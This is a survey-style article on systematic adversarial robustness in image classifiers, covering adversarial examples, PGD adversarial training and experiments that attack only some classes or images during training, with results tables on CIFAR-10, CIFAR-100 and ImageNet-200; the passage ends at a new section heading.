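# Systematic adversarial robustness: does robustness carry over to new combinations of perturbation and class?

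## What systematic adversarial robustness means

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It has systematic adversarial robustness if it resists a kind of perturbation, a small change designed to cause errors, on pictures of one class even though its training included that kind of perturbation only on pictures of other classes. Suppose the training data contain ordinary pictures of trucks and cats, but only cat pictures are perturbed. If the trained classifier also withstands perturbed pictures of trucks, its robustness has carried over to a new combination of class and perturbation. The idea combines research on adversarial examples, which is part of machine learning security, with research on systematic generalisation, which began as an argument about human thought.

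### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They maximised a network's error to find a barely perceptible change to a picture that made the network misclassify it. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify the picture, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

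The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to a network called GoogLeNet and computed, for every value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. They then shifted all the values at once by 0.007 in the harmful direction, which is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. A human viewer sees the same panda as before. GoogLeNet's label changed to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes. In symbols, the altered image is

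$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which the loss rises.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such a small change can have a large effect because it adds up over many inputs. A unit multiplies each of its $n$ input values by a weight and sums the products. If the weights have an average size of $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum moves by more than 1,000 times the average size of a weight, though no single value has changed visibly. Researchers have since proposed competing explanations,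 and the question remains open. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

What counts as a slight change depends on the threat model, the statement of what an attacker may do. It fixes a perturbation type (a family of allowed changes), a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (the largest change allowed within that family), and the attacker's knowledge of the model. The most studied types measure the change $\delta$ with an Lp norm:

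$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any single value, while the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) allows an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an attacker can change every value by about 0.009, or change a single value by half its full range. An L-infinity budget of 0.009 allows only the first of these changes. Rotation and blur are also perturbation types, with an angle or a width as the budget.

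The attacker's knowledge also makes a large difference. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute gradients through it directly. Without the weights, an attacker can prepare the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 46% of pictures when the attacker had the weights and more than 64% when the attacker did not. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, therefore means little without its threat model. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly.

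### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: training on perturbed inputs, recomputed at each step to maximise the model's loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. In the inner maximization, the attacker picks the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on each image. The trainer then picks weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the data, which is the outer minimization.

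No formula yields the inner maximum for a deep network, so an attack loop approximates it. The common choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The loop starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has led outside the allowed set, the loop brings the image back to the nearest allowed point, and then it repeats. For an L-infinity limit, one step is

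$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the return to the allowed set. After the last step the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its correct label. Since the update changes the network, the old perturbation may no longer be the worst one, and the loop starts afresh when the same image next comes up.

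The method works because it searches for the worst change. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version with a single attack step, which cut one network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Unlike an attacker's changes, random changes mostly cancel out in the sum described above.

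Whether the loop comes close to the true maximum has to be tested empirically. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their results are decent evidence for this but don't prove it. Losch (2024), in *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations*, acknowledges that adversarial training provides only empirical robustness, so an attacker with enough time and computing power might still succeed.

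The method also takes a lot of computation. With seven attack steps, which Losch and colleagues describe as the conventional minimum, each image needs eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Trainers normally do this extra computation for images of every class.

### Systematic generalisation

The other half of the idea is systematic generalisation, which in machine learning means correctly handling new combinations of elements that a model learned separately. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) traces the idea to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who observed in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard the second sentence.

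A model might be trained on pictures of metal cylinders, rubber cubes and rubber spheres, then tested on rubber cylinders. It has seen the material and the shape, but never together. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment with 29 held-out pairs in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, removing each pair from both the training pictures and the questions about them. They define the systematicity gap as the difference in accuracy between held-out and familiar pairs, so a model that scores 95% on familiar pairs and 80% on rubber cylinders has a gap of 15 points. For their main model, the average gap on complex scenes settled at 5 to 6 points. More training data of the same kind did not close it, but a greater variety of combinations did. The gap was usually close to zero for pairs of attribute types with 16 or more possible combinations, such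 as colour with shape.

A model can learn every part and still fail on new combinations of them. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a test called SQOOP, in which a model sees an image of five scattered letters and digits and must answer whether one is in a certain spatial relation to another, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The 36 symbols and four relations allow 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each first symbol in a question is paired with only one second symbol during training, and the model is tested on all the other pairs. Every version has a million training examples, so the amount of data can't explain differences in results between versions.

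Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, had error rates under 1% when training covered all the pairs. On the hardest version, their error rates averaged about 14% and 35%. A network built from separate modules, with one module for each object feeding a third for the relation, solved every version. When Bahdanau and colleagues had the network learn how to wire the modules, it often failed to find this arrangement. Chance also affected the results. In 3 of 15 runs on the hardest version, MAC reached an error rate of about 0.5%, while other runs of the same network failed. A single trained model is therefore weak evidence about whether a method generalises systematically.

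### From attributes to perturbations

Omran brought robustness into this research in his doctoral thesis, *From Pixels to People* (2021), where he argued that future image datasets should aim at "combinatorial robustness". Omran and Schiele (2022) turned this into an experimental setting in *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition*. Instead of pairing shapes with materials, as earlier tests had, they paired object classes with image attributes such as rotation, corruption or abstract depiction, and left chosen pairs out of training. They produced the attributes by applying synthetic operations to existing photographs, which let them control exactly which pairs occurred while keeping the pictures natural and the dataset large. Their companion paper, *Are We Viewing the Problem of Robust Generalisation Through the Appropriate Lens?* (2022), named the requirement "systematic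 robustness".

Omran and Schiele argued that robust behaviour should transfer flexibly across familiar classes, because a recogniser that has to learn it separately for every class can never have enough data. A system with 1,000 classes and ten troublesome conditions has 10,000 pairs to cover, and each further class adds ten more. Related research on rare combinations often assumes that every pair occurs at least a few times. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) points out that many methods for improving accuracy on uncommon pairs, such as a cow on sand, work by giving more weight to the few examples available. Reweighting can't be applied to pairs that have no examples. Omran and Schiele's models handled these missing pairs less well than earlier results had suggested.

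Losch and colleagues extended the requirement from rotations and corruptions, which need no adversary, to adversarial perturbations. They noted that ordinary adversarial training attacks images of all classes, so good robust accuracy does not show whether the model has learned a generic robustness or a separate one for each class. They defined a model as having systematic adversarial robustness if it generalises to "novel combinations of perturbations and classes that were separately encountered during training". To test for this, they attacked images of only some classes during training, and found substantial robustness on the rest.

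Blur applies the same operation to every image, whereas an adversarial attack computes each perturbation from the image, its label and the network's current weights. A perturbation that makes the network misclassify a cat may have no effect on a truck. The two attacks share the procedure for finding the perturbation and the limit on its size. A classifier therefore cannot pass the test by learning to undo one known distortion, so if robustness does carry over to a new combination, the result is stronger than it would be for blur.

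### Four tests on one grid

The possible tests are easiest to tell apart on a grid whose rows are classes and whose columns are perturbation types, each at a fixed budget. Cells labeled "Trained" are the combinations included in training, and every other cell is labeled with the test it provides.

| Class | Clean | L2 noise | Rotation | Blur | L2 noise with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | trained | trained | trained | new type | composition |
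| Car | trained | trained | trained | new type | composition |
| Truck | trained | held-out pair | trained | new type | mixed |
| Zebra | absent | new class | new class | mixed | mixed |

A truck under L2 noise is a held-out pair because training included trucks and L2 noise, but never together. This matches the formal definition in *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (2022), which requires that training and test share no combination of factors, while every value of each factor occurs in training. The experiments by Losch and colleagues use a sparser grid, with only the clean column and one column of attacks, so the held-out classes appear in training only in clean form.

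The training data contains no zebras, and a classifier cannot give a label that is not on its list. To test a new class, researchers usually keep most of the network's layers and train a new final part on a second dataset, so they are testing robustness on a downstream task. Success suggests that the robustness comes from general features of the network. Failure is harder to interpret because the dataset, the final layers and the classes have all changed at once.

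A blurred cat tests the classifier on a type of perturbation that training did not include for any class. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, call this extrapolation and distinguish it from recombining known values. In over 5,000 training runs on six datasets of labelled objects, none of their models generalised properly to unseen attribute values, while many did far better on new combinations of seen ones. These experiments did not involve attacks, so they don't directly measure adversarial robustness, but the distinction applies there too. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) calls it a core issue that robustness to one type of attack often fails to transfer to others. That finding concerns attack types absent from training, and it leaves open whether a model trained against an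 attack on some classes also resists that attack on other classes.

The last column applies two known perturbation types to the same picture. Scholars of systematic generalisation would recognise this as one of their problems, since the parts are familiar and only the combination is new. But the new combination is of two perturbations, and training included both of them on that class. A classifier might handle a rotated cat with L2 noise and still fail on a truck with L2 noise alone. Cells marked "mixed" change two things at once, so they cannot show which change caused a failure.

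Strictly speaking, only tests on held-out pairs of perturbation and class measure systematic adversarial robustness. Few experiments have tested such pairs with adversarial perturbations, so related evidence from new classes, new perturbation types and compositions of perturbations also matters.

### Two extremes and their cost

The possible results lie between two extremes. Robustness to a perturbation type might be one general skill that a network learns from any sufficient set of examples and applies to every class. Accuracy in the truck cell should then be as high as if training had included attacks on trucks. A stronger version of this hypothesis is that one skill covers all perturbations, in which case accuracy should be high in the blur column too. At the other extreme, a network might learn robustness separately for each cell, so that training on attacked cats protects only cats.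 Accuracy in the truck cell should then match that of a network without adversarial training, which Losch and colleagues report as practically 0% for CIFAR-10 under their L2 budget.

The hypotheses also imply very different amounts of training computation. With seven attack steps, training that attacks a share $f$ of the images takes $1 + 7f$ gradient computations per image on average, so attacking every image takes 8 and attacking one class in ten takes 1.7. If robustness were a general skill, attacking one class in ten might give nearly all the protection, and a new class would need only clean images. If robustness had to be learned separately for each combination of class and perturbation type, a system with 1,000 classes and five perturbation types would need training on attacked images for 5,000 combinations, and every new class would add five. Any combination the trainers skipped would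 also be a weak spot for an attacker to find.

Real classifiers may fall between these extremes, and researchers have interpreted the evidence in four ways. One view is that robustness carries over, at least in good part, to classes that were never attacked. Another is that classifiers learn robustness class by class, so average figures hide the classes that remain vulnerable. A third is that robustness is tied to the perturbation type, whether or not it carries over between classes. The fourth is that robustness to new combinations does not arise on its own, so developers must either train for those combinations or build the ability to handle them into the model.

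## The view that robustness carries over to classes never attacked

The main evidence for this view comes from experiments in which Losch and colleagues attacked only some classes during training. In every CIFAR-10 run with a single attacked class, the classifier withstood a fair share of attacks on the other nine. How much robustness carries over depends on the attacked class and, even more, on the perturbation budget.

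### Attacking only part of the training data

The method, subset adversarial training, splits the training images into a set $A$, which the trainer attacks, and a set $B$, which stays clean. In class-subset adversarial training (CSAT), the split runs between classes, so $A$ holds every image of the attacked classes and $B$ every image of the unattacked ones. The trainer looks for weights that solve

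$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ w_A \, \mathbb{1}_{A}(x,y) \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \; + \; w_B \, \mathbb{1}_{B}(x,y) \, L(\theta, x, y) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}_A$ equals 1 for an image in $A$ and 0 for any other, and $\mathbb{1}_B$ does the same for $B$, so each image contributes only one of the two terms. The factors $w_A$ and $w_B$ weight the two terms, and both are normally 1. The formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training if $A$ contains the whole training set, and to training without attacks if $A$ is empty.

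Suppose cat is the only attacked class when training on CIFAR-10 in random batches of 128 images, about 13 of them cats. The attack loop alters each cat image in seven steps of length 0.1, keeping the total change within 0.5, and the trainer computes the loss on the result with the label "cat". For every other image, such as a truck, the trainer computes the loss on the original photograph with its correct label. One update to the weights then lowers the average loss over the whole batch. Each cat image requires eight gradient computations and every other image requires one, so the batch requires about 220, compared with 1,024 for full adversarial training.

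Pictures of cats and trucks pass through the same layers, so an update that helps the network classify an altered cat correctly also changes how it processes trucks. But the training objective doesn't reward it for classifying altered trucks correctly.

The split stays fixed throughout training, which the test requires. Earlier methods to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training also left some images unattacked, but they changed which ones as training went on. As Losch and colleagues point out, these methods probably train the network on an attacked version of every image, so they test whether robustness carries over no better than ordinary adversarial training does.

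The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (pictures of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet-200. ImageNet-200 has larger photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen to keep the collection's variety but leave out near-duplicates such as similar breeds of dog. The L2 budget was 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets and 3.0 for ImageNet-200. The larger pictures have about 150,000 values, so a budget of 3.0 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.008, which is close to the 0.009 that a budget of 0.5 allows on CIFAR-10.

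The researchers trained with seven-step PGD attacks and tested with AutoAttack, a standard series of strong attacks in which an image counts as robust only if every attack fails. This makes the results more credible, since a network might learn to resist the attack it trained on and still fail against a better one.

The design has one small leak. Networks often lose robustness late in adversarial training, so Losch and colleagues saved versions from several stages, ran AutoAttack on a tenth of the test pictures, and kept the most robust version for the final test on the other nine tenths. That first tenth includes perturbed pictures of the unattacked classes, which a strict test would have kept out of every decision. The effect is probably small because there were so few versions to choose from.

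### One attacked class

Losch and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different attacked class. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.5, with the attacked class in bold.

| Attacked in training | plane | car | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck | Mean, unattacked classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 |
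| Plane | **89** | 57 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 38 | 28 | 46 | 25.7 |
| Car | 28 | **94** | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 32 | 24 | 35 | 17.1 |
| Bird | 33 | 57 | **80** | 12 | 12 | 24 | 28 | 45 | 41 | 56 | 34.3 |
| Cat | 41 | 61 | 28 | **50** | 16 | 25 | 28 | 50 | 37 | 53 | 37.8 |
| Deer | 36 | 62 | 24 | 8 | **84** | 24 | 26 | 41 | 35 | 52 | 34.2 |
| Dog | 34 | 55 | 28 | 11 | 16 | **61** | 30 | 49 | 36 | 54 | 34.9 |
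| Frog | 27 | 58 | 17 | 10 | 11 | 18 | **93** | 42 | 27 | 44 | 28.4 |
| Horse | 31 | 55 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 24 | **89** | 33 | 47 | 27.3 |
| Ship | 34 | 56 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 35 | **92** | 47 | 24.5 |
| Truck | 33 | 35 | 15 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 14 | 37 | 32 | **92** | 21.9 |
| All ten | **77** | **85** | **53** | **41** | **60** | **53** | **77** | **79** | **81** | **81** | – |

Attacking only cats gives 37.8% on the nine other classes, about half of what full adversarial training gives on them. Attacking only cars gives 17.1% on the other nine. The first average leaves out cats, the hardest class, and the second leaves out cars, the easiest, but this explains little of the gap. On the eight classes that neither run attacked, the averages are about 35% and 19%.

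Each row comes from a single trained network, so small differences between rows, such as the one between bird and dog, mean little. The broad pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because all ten runs show carry-over and each of the six animal classes produces more of it than any of the four vehicle classes.

Cars and trucks protect each other less than other classes protect them, although one would expect similar classes to protect each other best. Attacking cars gives trucks 35%, less than attacking any other class does; attacking cats gives them 53%, and attacking birds 56%. Cars likewise reach only 35% when trucks are attacked, but at least 55% when any class other than these two is attacked. The table does partly support the expectation, because attacking cars gives trucks more than it gives cats, deer, dogs and birds, which all stay below 10%.

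A possible reason is a bias that single-class training builds in. Every perturbed picture in the car run is a car, so training rewards the network for labelling doubtful pictures "car". Consistent with this, the attacked class ends up more robust in all ten runs than it does under full adversarial training, with 94% against 85% for car and 80% against 53% for bird. Such a bias would do the most harm to classes that the network already tends to confuse with the attacked one, as it might confuse trucks with cars. The accuracies can't confirm or rule out this explanation because they don't show which wrong label the network gave. If this explanation is right, the bias hides some of the robustness that carries over, so the table understates it.

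The protection also varies widely among the classes that receive it. Cat never gets above 12% when another class is attacked. It is a hard class that reaches only 41% even with full adversarial training, but 12 out of 41 is still a much smaller share than car gets in most runs. Cat therefore gains the least from attacks on other classes, even though attacking it helps them the most.

### The effect of the budget

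Losch and colleagues repeated the ten runs with half the budget and with twice the budget. The figures are again the average robust accuracy in percent on the nine unattacked classes.

| Attacked class | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 27.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Car | 27.6 | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| Bird | 55.6 | 34.3 | 9.1 |
| Cat | 58.0 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Deer | 59.0 | 34.2 | 8.4 |
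| Dog | 35.6 | 34.9 | 14.1 |
| Frog | 39.5 | 28.4 | 6.9 |
| Horse | 33.1 | 27.3 | 5.4 |
| Ship | 30.6 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Truck | 29.3 | 21.9 | 7.0 |

At a budget of 1.0, carry-over falls to between 3.1% and 14.1%. This is still more than a network without adversarial training achieves at half the budget, but it is little protection. It is the most discouraging result in the paper for anyone who hopes to attack only a few classes during training and leave the rest clean.

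It is less clear what the drop shows about carry-over itself, because a larger budget makes the test harder for every network, including one trained on attacks against all ten classes. Distinguishing a decline in carry-over from a general decline in robustness would require results for full adversarial training at each budget, but the charts include them only for 0.5. Losch conjectures in his thesis that a larger budget makes the network's features more specific to each class and therefore less useful for other classes. He adds that robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on new images declines as training continues, may make this worse.

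The difference between the columns also varies between runs in a way that the change in budget alone does not explain. When the budget doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the deer run loses 25 points and the dog run loses less than one. Each network was trained and tested at the same budget, so the two columns compare different networks as well as different attacks. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance.

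### More attacked classes

There are too many ways to choose several classes to try them all, so Losch and colleagues needed a rule. They ranked the classes by prediction entropy, which measures how uncertain a classifier is about an image:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(f(x)) \, \log \sigma_i(f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, $N$ the number of classes and $\sigma_i(f(x))$ the probability it assigns to class $i$. The entropy is zero if all the probability lies on one class, and largest if every class is equally likely. The researchers trained a network without attacks, computed the entropy for each training image after every pass through the data, and averaged it over the passes and then over the images of each class. By this measure, cat and dog were the hardest classes of CIFAR-10, and truck and car were the easiest.

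They then attacked the two, four, six or eight hardest classes and compared each choice with ten random choices of the same size. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, attacking the hardest classes gave better robust accuracy than attacking random ones for two, four and six classes, and about the same for eight. The hardest-first choice also did better on the unattacked classes alone, but that comparison is biased in its favour because it leaves the easiest classes unattacked. When the six hardest classes are attacked, the remaining four are horse, ship, truck and car. Full adversarial training reaches about 81% on these four, compared with 69% on all ten.

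A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, made from five related classes of CIFAR-100, and attacked only that class. They repeated this with 20 groups, including fish, furniture and trees, and always tested on the original ten classes. Robust accuracy again rose with the entropy of the attacked class. Rodents gave the best result, 33.3% robust accuracy on the ten classes, from just 2,500 attacked images, less than 5% of the training data. So the link between difficulty and carry-over isn't merely due to which classes are left for the test. This may be the most striking result for the view that robustness is a shared skill, because none of the ten test classes had been attacked.

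The ranking matters less on the larger datasets. The researchers tried nine subset sizes on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and added a third strategy, choosing the easiest classes first. Unattacked classes gained robustness at every size, and gained most when the attacked classes were hard. Over the whole test set, however, choosing classes at random worked as well as using the ranking, and on ImageNet-200 even the gap between hardest first and easiest first was small.

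The rankings also show that the advantage of animals on CIFAR-10 does not hold on every dataset. The hardest classes of CIFAR-100 are again mostly animals, with otter, lizard and seal at the top. On ImageNet-200 the hardest classes are mostly objects, led by spatula, shovel and syringe, while flamingos and monarch butterflies are among the easiest. Losch and colleagues suggest that such objects are harder to tell apart because people often appear in the pictures with them.

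### Giving up clean accuracy for robustness

Networks that train on few attacks keep more of their clean accuracy. In the cat run it is 91.0%, against 89.2% with full adversarial training. Losch and colleagues asked whether they could give up some of this accuracy for better protection. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which $\beta$ sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy. The table shows the results in percent when cat is the only attacked class.

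| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, cat | Robust accuracy, nine unattacked classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without TRADES | 91.0 | 49.6 | 37.8 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 92.4 | 41.5 | 32.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 85.9 | 70.2 | 42.1 |
| TRADES, β = 12 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 42.9 |
| TRADES, β = 24 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 41.8 |

The best setting for the unattacked classes, $\beta = 12$, raises their robust accuracy by 5.1 points to 42.9%. Clean accuracy falls by 10 points, and the attacked class, cats, gains 28.6 points of robust accuracy. Raising $\beta$ to 24 helps cats slightly more but slightly lowers robust accuracy on the other classes. Most of the extra robustness therefore stays with the attacked class. The 42.9% is higher than the previous best figure for the carry-over view, but the results suggest that a stronger robustness objective alone will not close the gap to full training.

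### Splitting by image instead of by class

In example-subset adversarial training (ESAT), $A$ and $B$ contain individual images, whatever their class. Losch and colleagues ranked all the training images by entropy and attacked the hardest ones. The table shows robust and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for several sizes of $A$, with and without TRADES.

| Attacked images | Robust | Clean | Robust, TRADES | Clean, TRADES |
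|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.1 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 87.0 |
| 10,000 | 59.1 | 91.2 | 62.1 | 87.4 |
| 25,000 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 67.7 | 84.3 |
| 40,000 | 68.7 | 89.4 | 66.4 | 88.0 |
| 50,000 (all) | 69.0 | 89.2 | 69.0 | 88.6 |

Attacking half the images gives 66.3%, compared with 69.0% for attacking all of them. It also cuts the gradient computations per image from 8 to 4.5, not counting the ordinary training run that the ranking requires. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, attacking half the images also comes close to full adversarial training.

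This result is not strong support for carry-over, because splitting the data by example does not test held-out classes. Half of the CIFAR-10 images will normally include many from every class, so the network trains on attacked trucks as well as attacked cats. It is then tested on attacks against new photographs of trucks, which is a familiar combination of class and perturbation. The result shows that a network can become robust on trucks in general without training on attacks against every truck image. This is a useful finding about redundancy in the data, but a network that learned robustness separately for each class could produce the same result.

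The difference shows up when the number of attacked images is the same. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Attacking the 5,000 cat images gives a robust accuracy of 39.0% over all ten classes, while attacking the 5,000 hardest images of any class gives 52.1%. Spreading the attacks over classes adds 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness is a single skill that a model can learn equally well from any sample of attacks.

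The choice of images to attack seems to matter little, as long as they aren't the easy ones. Attacking the easiest images gave much less robustness than attacking the hardest, but random images did about as well as the hardest on all three datasets. Replacing entropy with either of two other measures of difficulty also made little difference. On CIFAR-100, the three measures gave between 38.0% and 38.8% with half the images under attack. Losch and colleagues infer that closeness to the boundary between classes matters less than they had expected, and suggest that variety in the attacked images is more important.

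The minimum number of images that must be attacked during training can depend on the number of attack steps. Losch reports in his thesis that a single attack step gives nearly the same results as seven in most ESAT runs, but that single-step training yields near-zero robust accuracy when the trainer attacks 10,000 images or fewer. He attributes this to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. With an L-infinity budget, a similar collapse occurred even with several steps when the attacked images were few and hard.

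### Classes outside the training data

The same networks provide indirect evidence about classes that were absent from training altogether. Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200 with attacks on some of the images, then adapted it to a second dataset by training only a small new final part, without attacks. With attacks on 30% of the images in the first dataset, the network was about as robust on the second dataset as one trained with attacks on all of them. This held from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and from ImageNet-200 to Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and Flowers-102 (kinds of flower).

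The most distant pair was CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Attacking 5,000 source images was enough to match full adversarial training, and attacking 15,000 beat it, with about 22% robust accuracy compared with 20%. Although 22% is low, training on attacked images of things like otters and motorcycles gave digit recognition some protection.

However, the researchers got these results by weighting the attacked images much more heavily in training, which raised robustness on the second dataset but lowered it on the unattacked classes of the first. A class split also worked in this setting, but it needed more attacked data than an example split to reach the same level. A method that makes features more reusable can therefore reduce protection for the unattacked classes.

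### Later work on choosing which images to attack

Researchers working on partial adversarial training since then have mostly wanted to reduce the computation it takes, and they have split the data by image. Gupta and Narayan (2023) had already proposed, in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, finding the images that are easiest to attack and training adversarially on those alone. Their filter randomly shifts every pixel of an image by up to 60 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or draws a few thin lines across the image. If the network's predicted label changes in any of several tries, the image counts as vulnerable. About 30 to 40% of images do, and the filter runs again after every four passes through the data.

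On CIFAR-10 this cut training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours, and robust accuracy fell only from 86.10% to 85.46%. These accuracies are not comparable with those of Losch and colleagues, because Gupta and Narayan trained with a one-step attack, used a small L-infinity budget of 4/255 and did not test with AutoAttack. On ImageNet, training time fell less, from 64.1 to 53.5 hours.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) choose which images to attack anew in each batch. One version favours images with a small margin, the difference between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one. The other favours images that push the weights in the same direction as the batch as a whole. Both versions attack a quarter of the batch, and the network also trains on the clean version of every image. They object that the entropy ranking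 needs a separately trained network, whose estimates of its own uncertainty may be unreliable.

On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a 40-step PGD attack for testing, selection by margin gave a robust accuracy of 40.25%. Full adversarial training gave 38.02% and a random quarter gave 30.23%. The gradient version gave 32.19%, little better than the random quarter. These results conflict with the finding of Losch and colleagues that random images do as well as hard ones. The two studies use different threat models and training losses, and either difference could explain the conflict.

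The attack used for the later result may also have been too weak. A network without any adversarial training kept 11.55% accuracy in this test, while Losch and colleagues found a near-zero figure with AutoAttack under their own budget. The reported accuracies come from PGD, although Ye and colleagues say in their description of the method that they also use AutoAttack. Training on CIFAR-10 took 199 minutes instead of 256, only about 22% less, which they describe as nearly a twofold reduction.

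The most direct criticism of the entropy ranking comes from Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They argue that entropy, loss and margin all describe the network's output at the image, while an attack exploits how the output changes nearby. They prove that for any margin, however large, and any loss, however small, some classifier has that margin and loss at a given image, yet its output changes arbitrarily fast close to that image. The ranking would rate such an image as safe, so it would not be attacked in training. The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not how often trained networks behave this way.

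Their alternative scores each image by how much a harmless alteration changes the output:

$$s(x) = \frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a flipped, shifted or partly erased copy of the image $x$, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The trainer attacks the 20 to 30% of each batch with the highest scores. Asante and colleagues report robust accuracy equal to or better than that of other methods on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the shortest training time of all the adversarial methods they compared. A weakness of the argument is that flipping a photograph changes its pixels far more than an attacker may. A high score therefore proves that the output changes quickly somewhere in a wide region around the image, and an attack has to stay in a much narrower one.

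If this criticism is right, it affects the efficiency of the entropy ranking but not the case for carry-over, which rests on the runs that left whole classes unattacked. Those runs include every possible single-class choice in CIFAR-10 and many random choices of several classes. None of the three other methods leaves a class unattacked, so they neither replicate nor contradict the class-split result. The table shows the differences.

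| Work | What decides which images to attack | Share attacked | When the choice changes | Tests held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losch and colleagues, CSAT | Class, by entropy or at random | One class upwards | Never | Yes |
| Losch and colleagues, ESAT | Entropy of the image, or chance | 10% upwards | Never | No |
| Gupta and Narayan | Label changes under noise or lines | 30–40% | Every four passes | No, saves computation |
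| Ye and colleagues | Small margin, or agreement with the batch | 25% | Every batch | No, saves computation |
| Asante and colleagues | Change in output under harmless alterations | 20–30% | Every batch | No, saves computation |

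## The view that robustness is learned class by class

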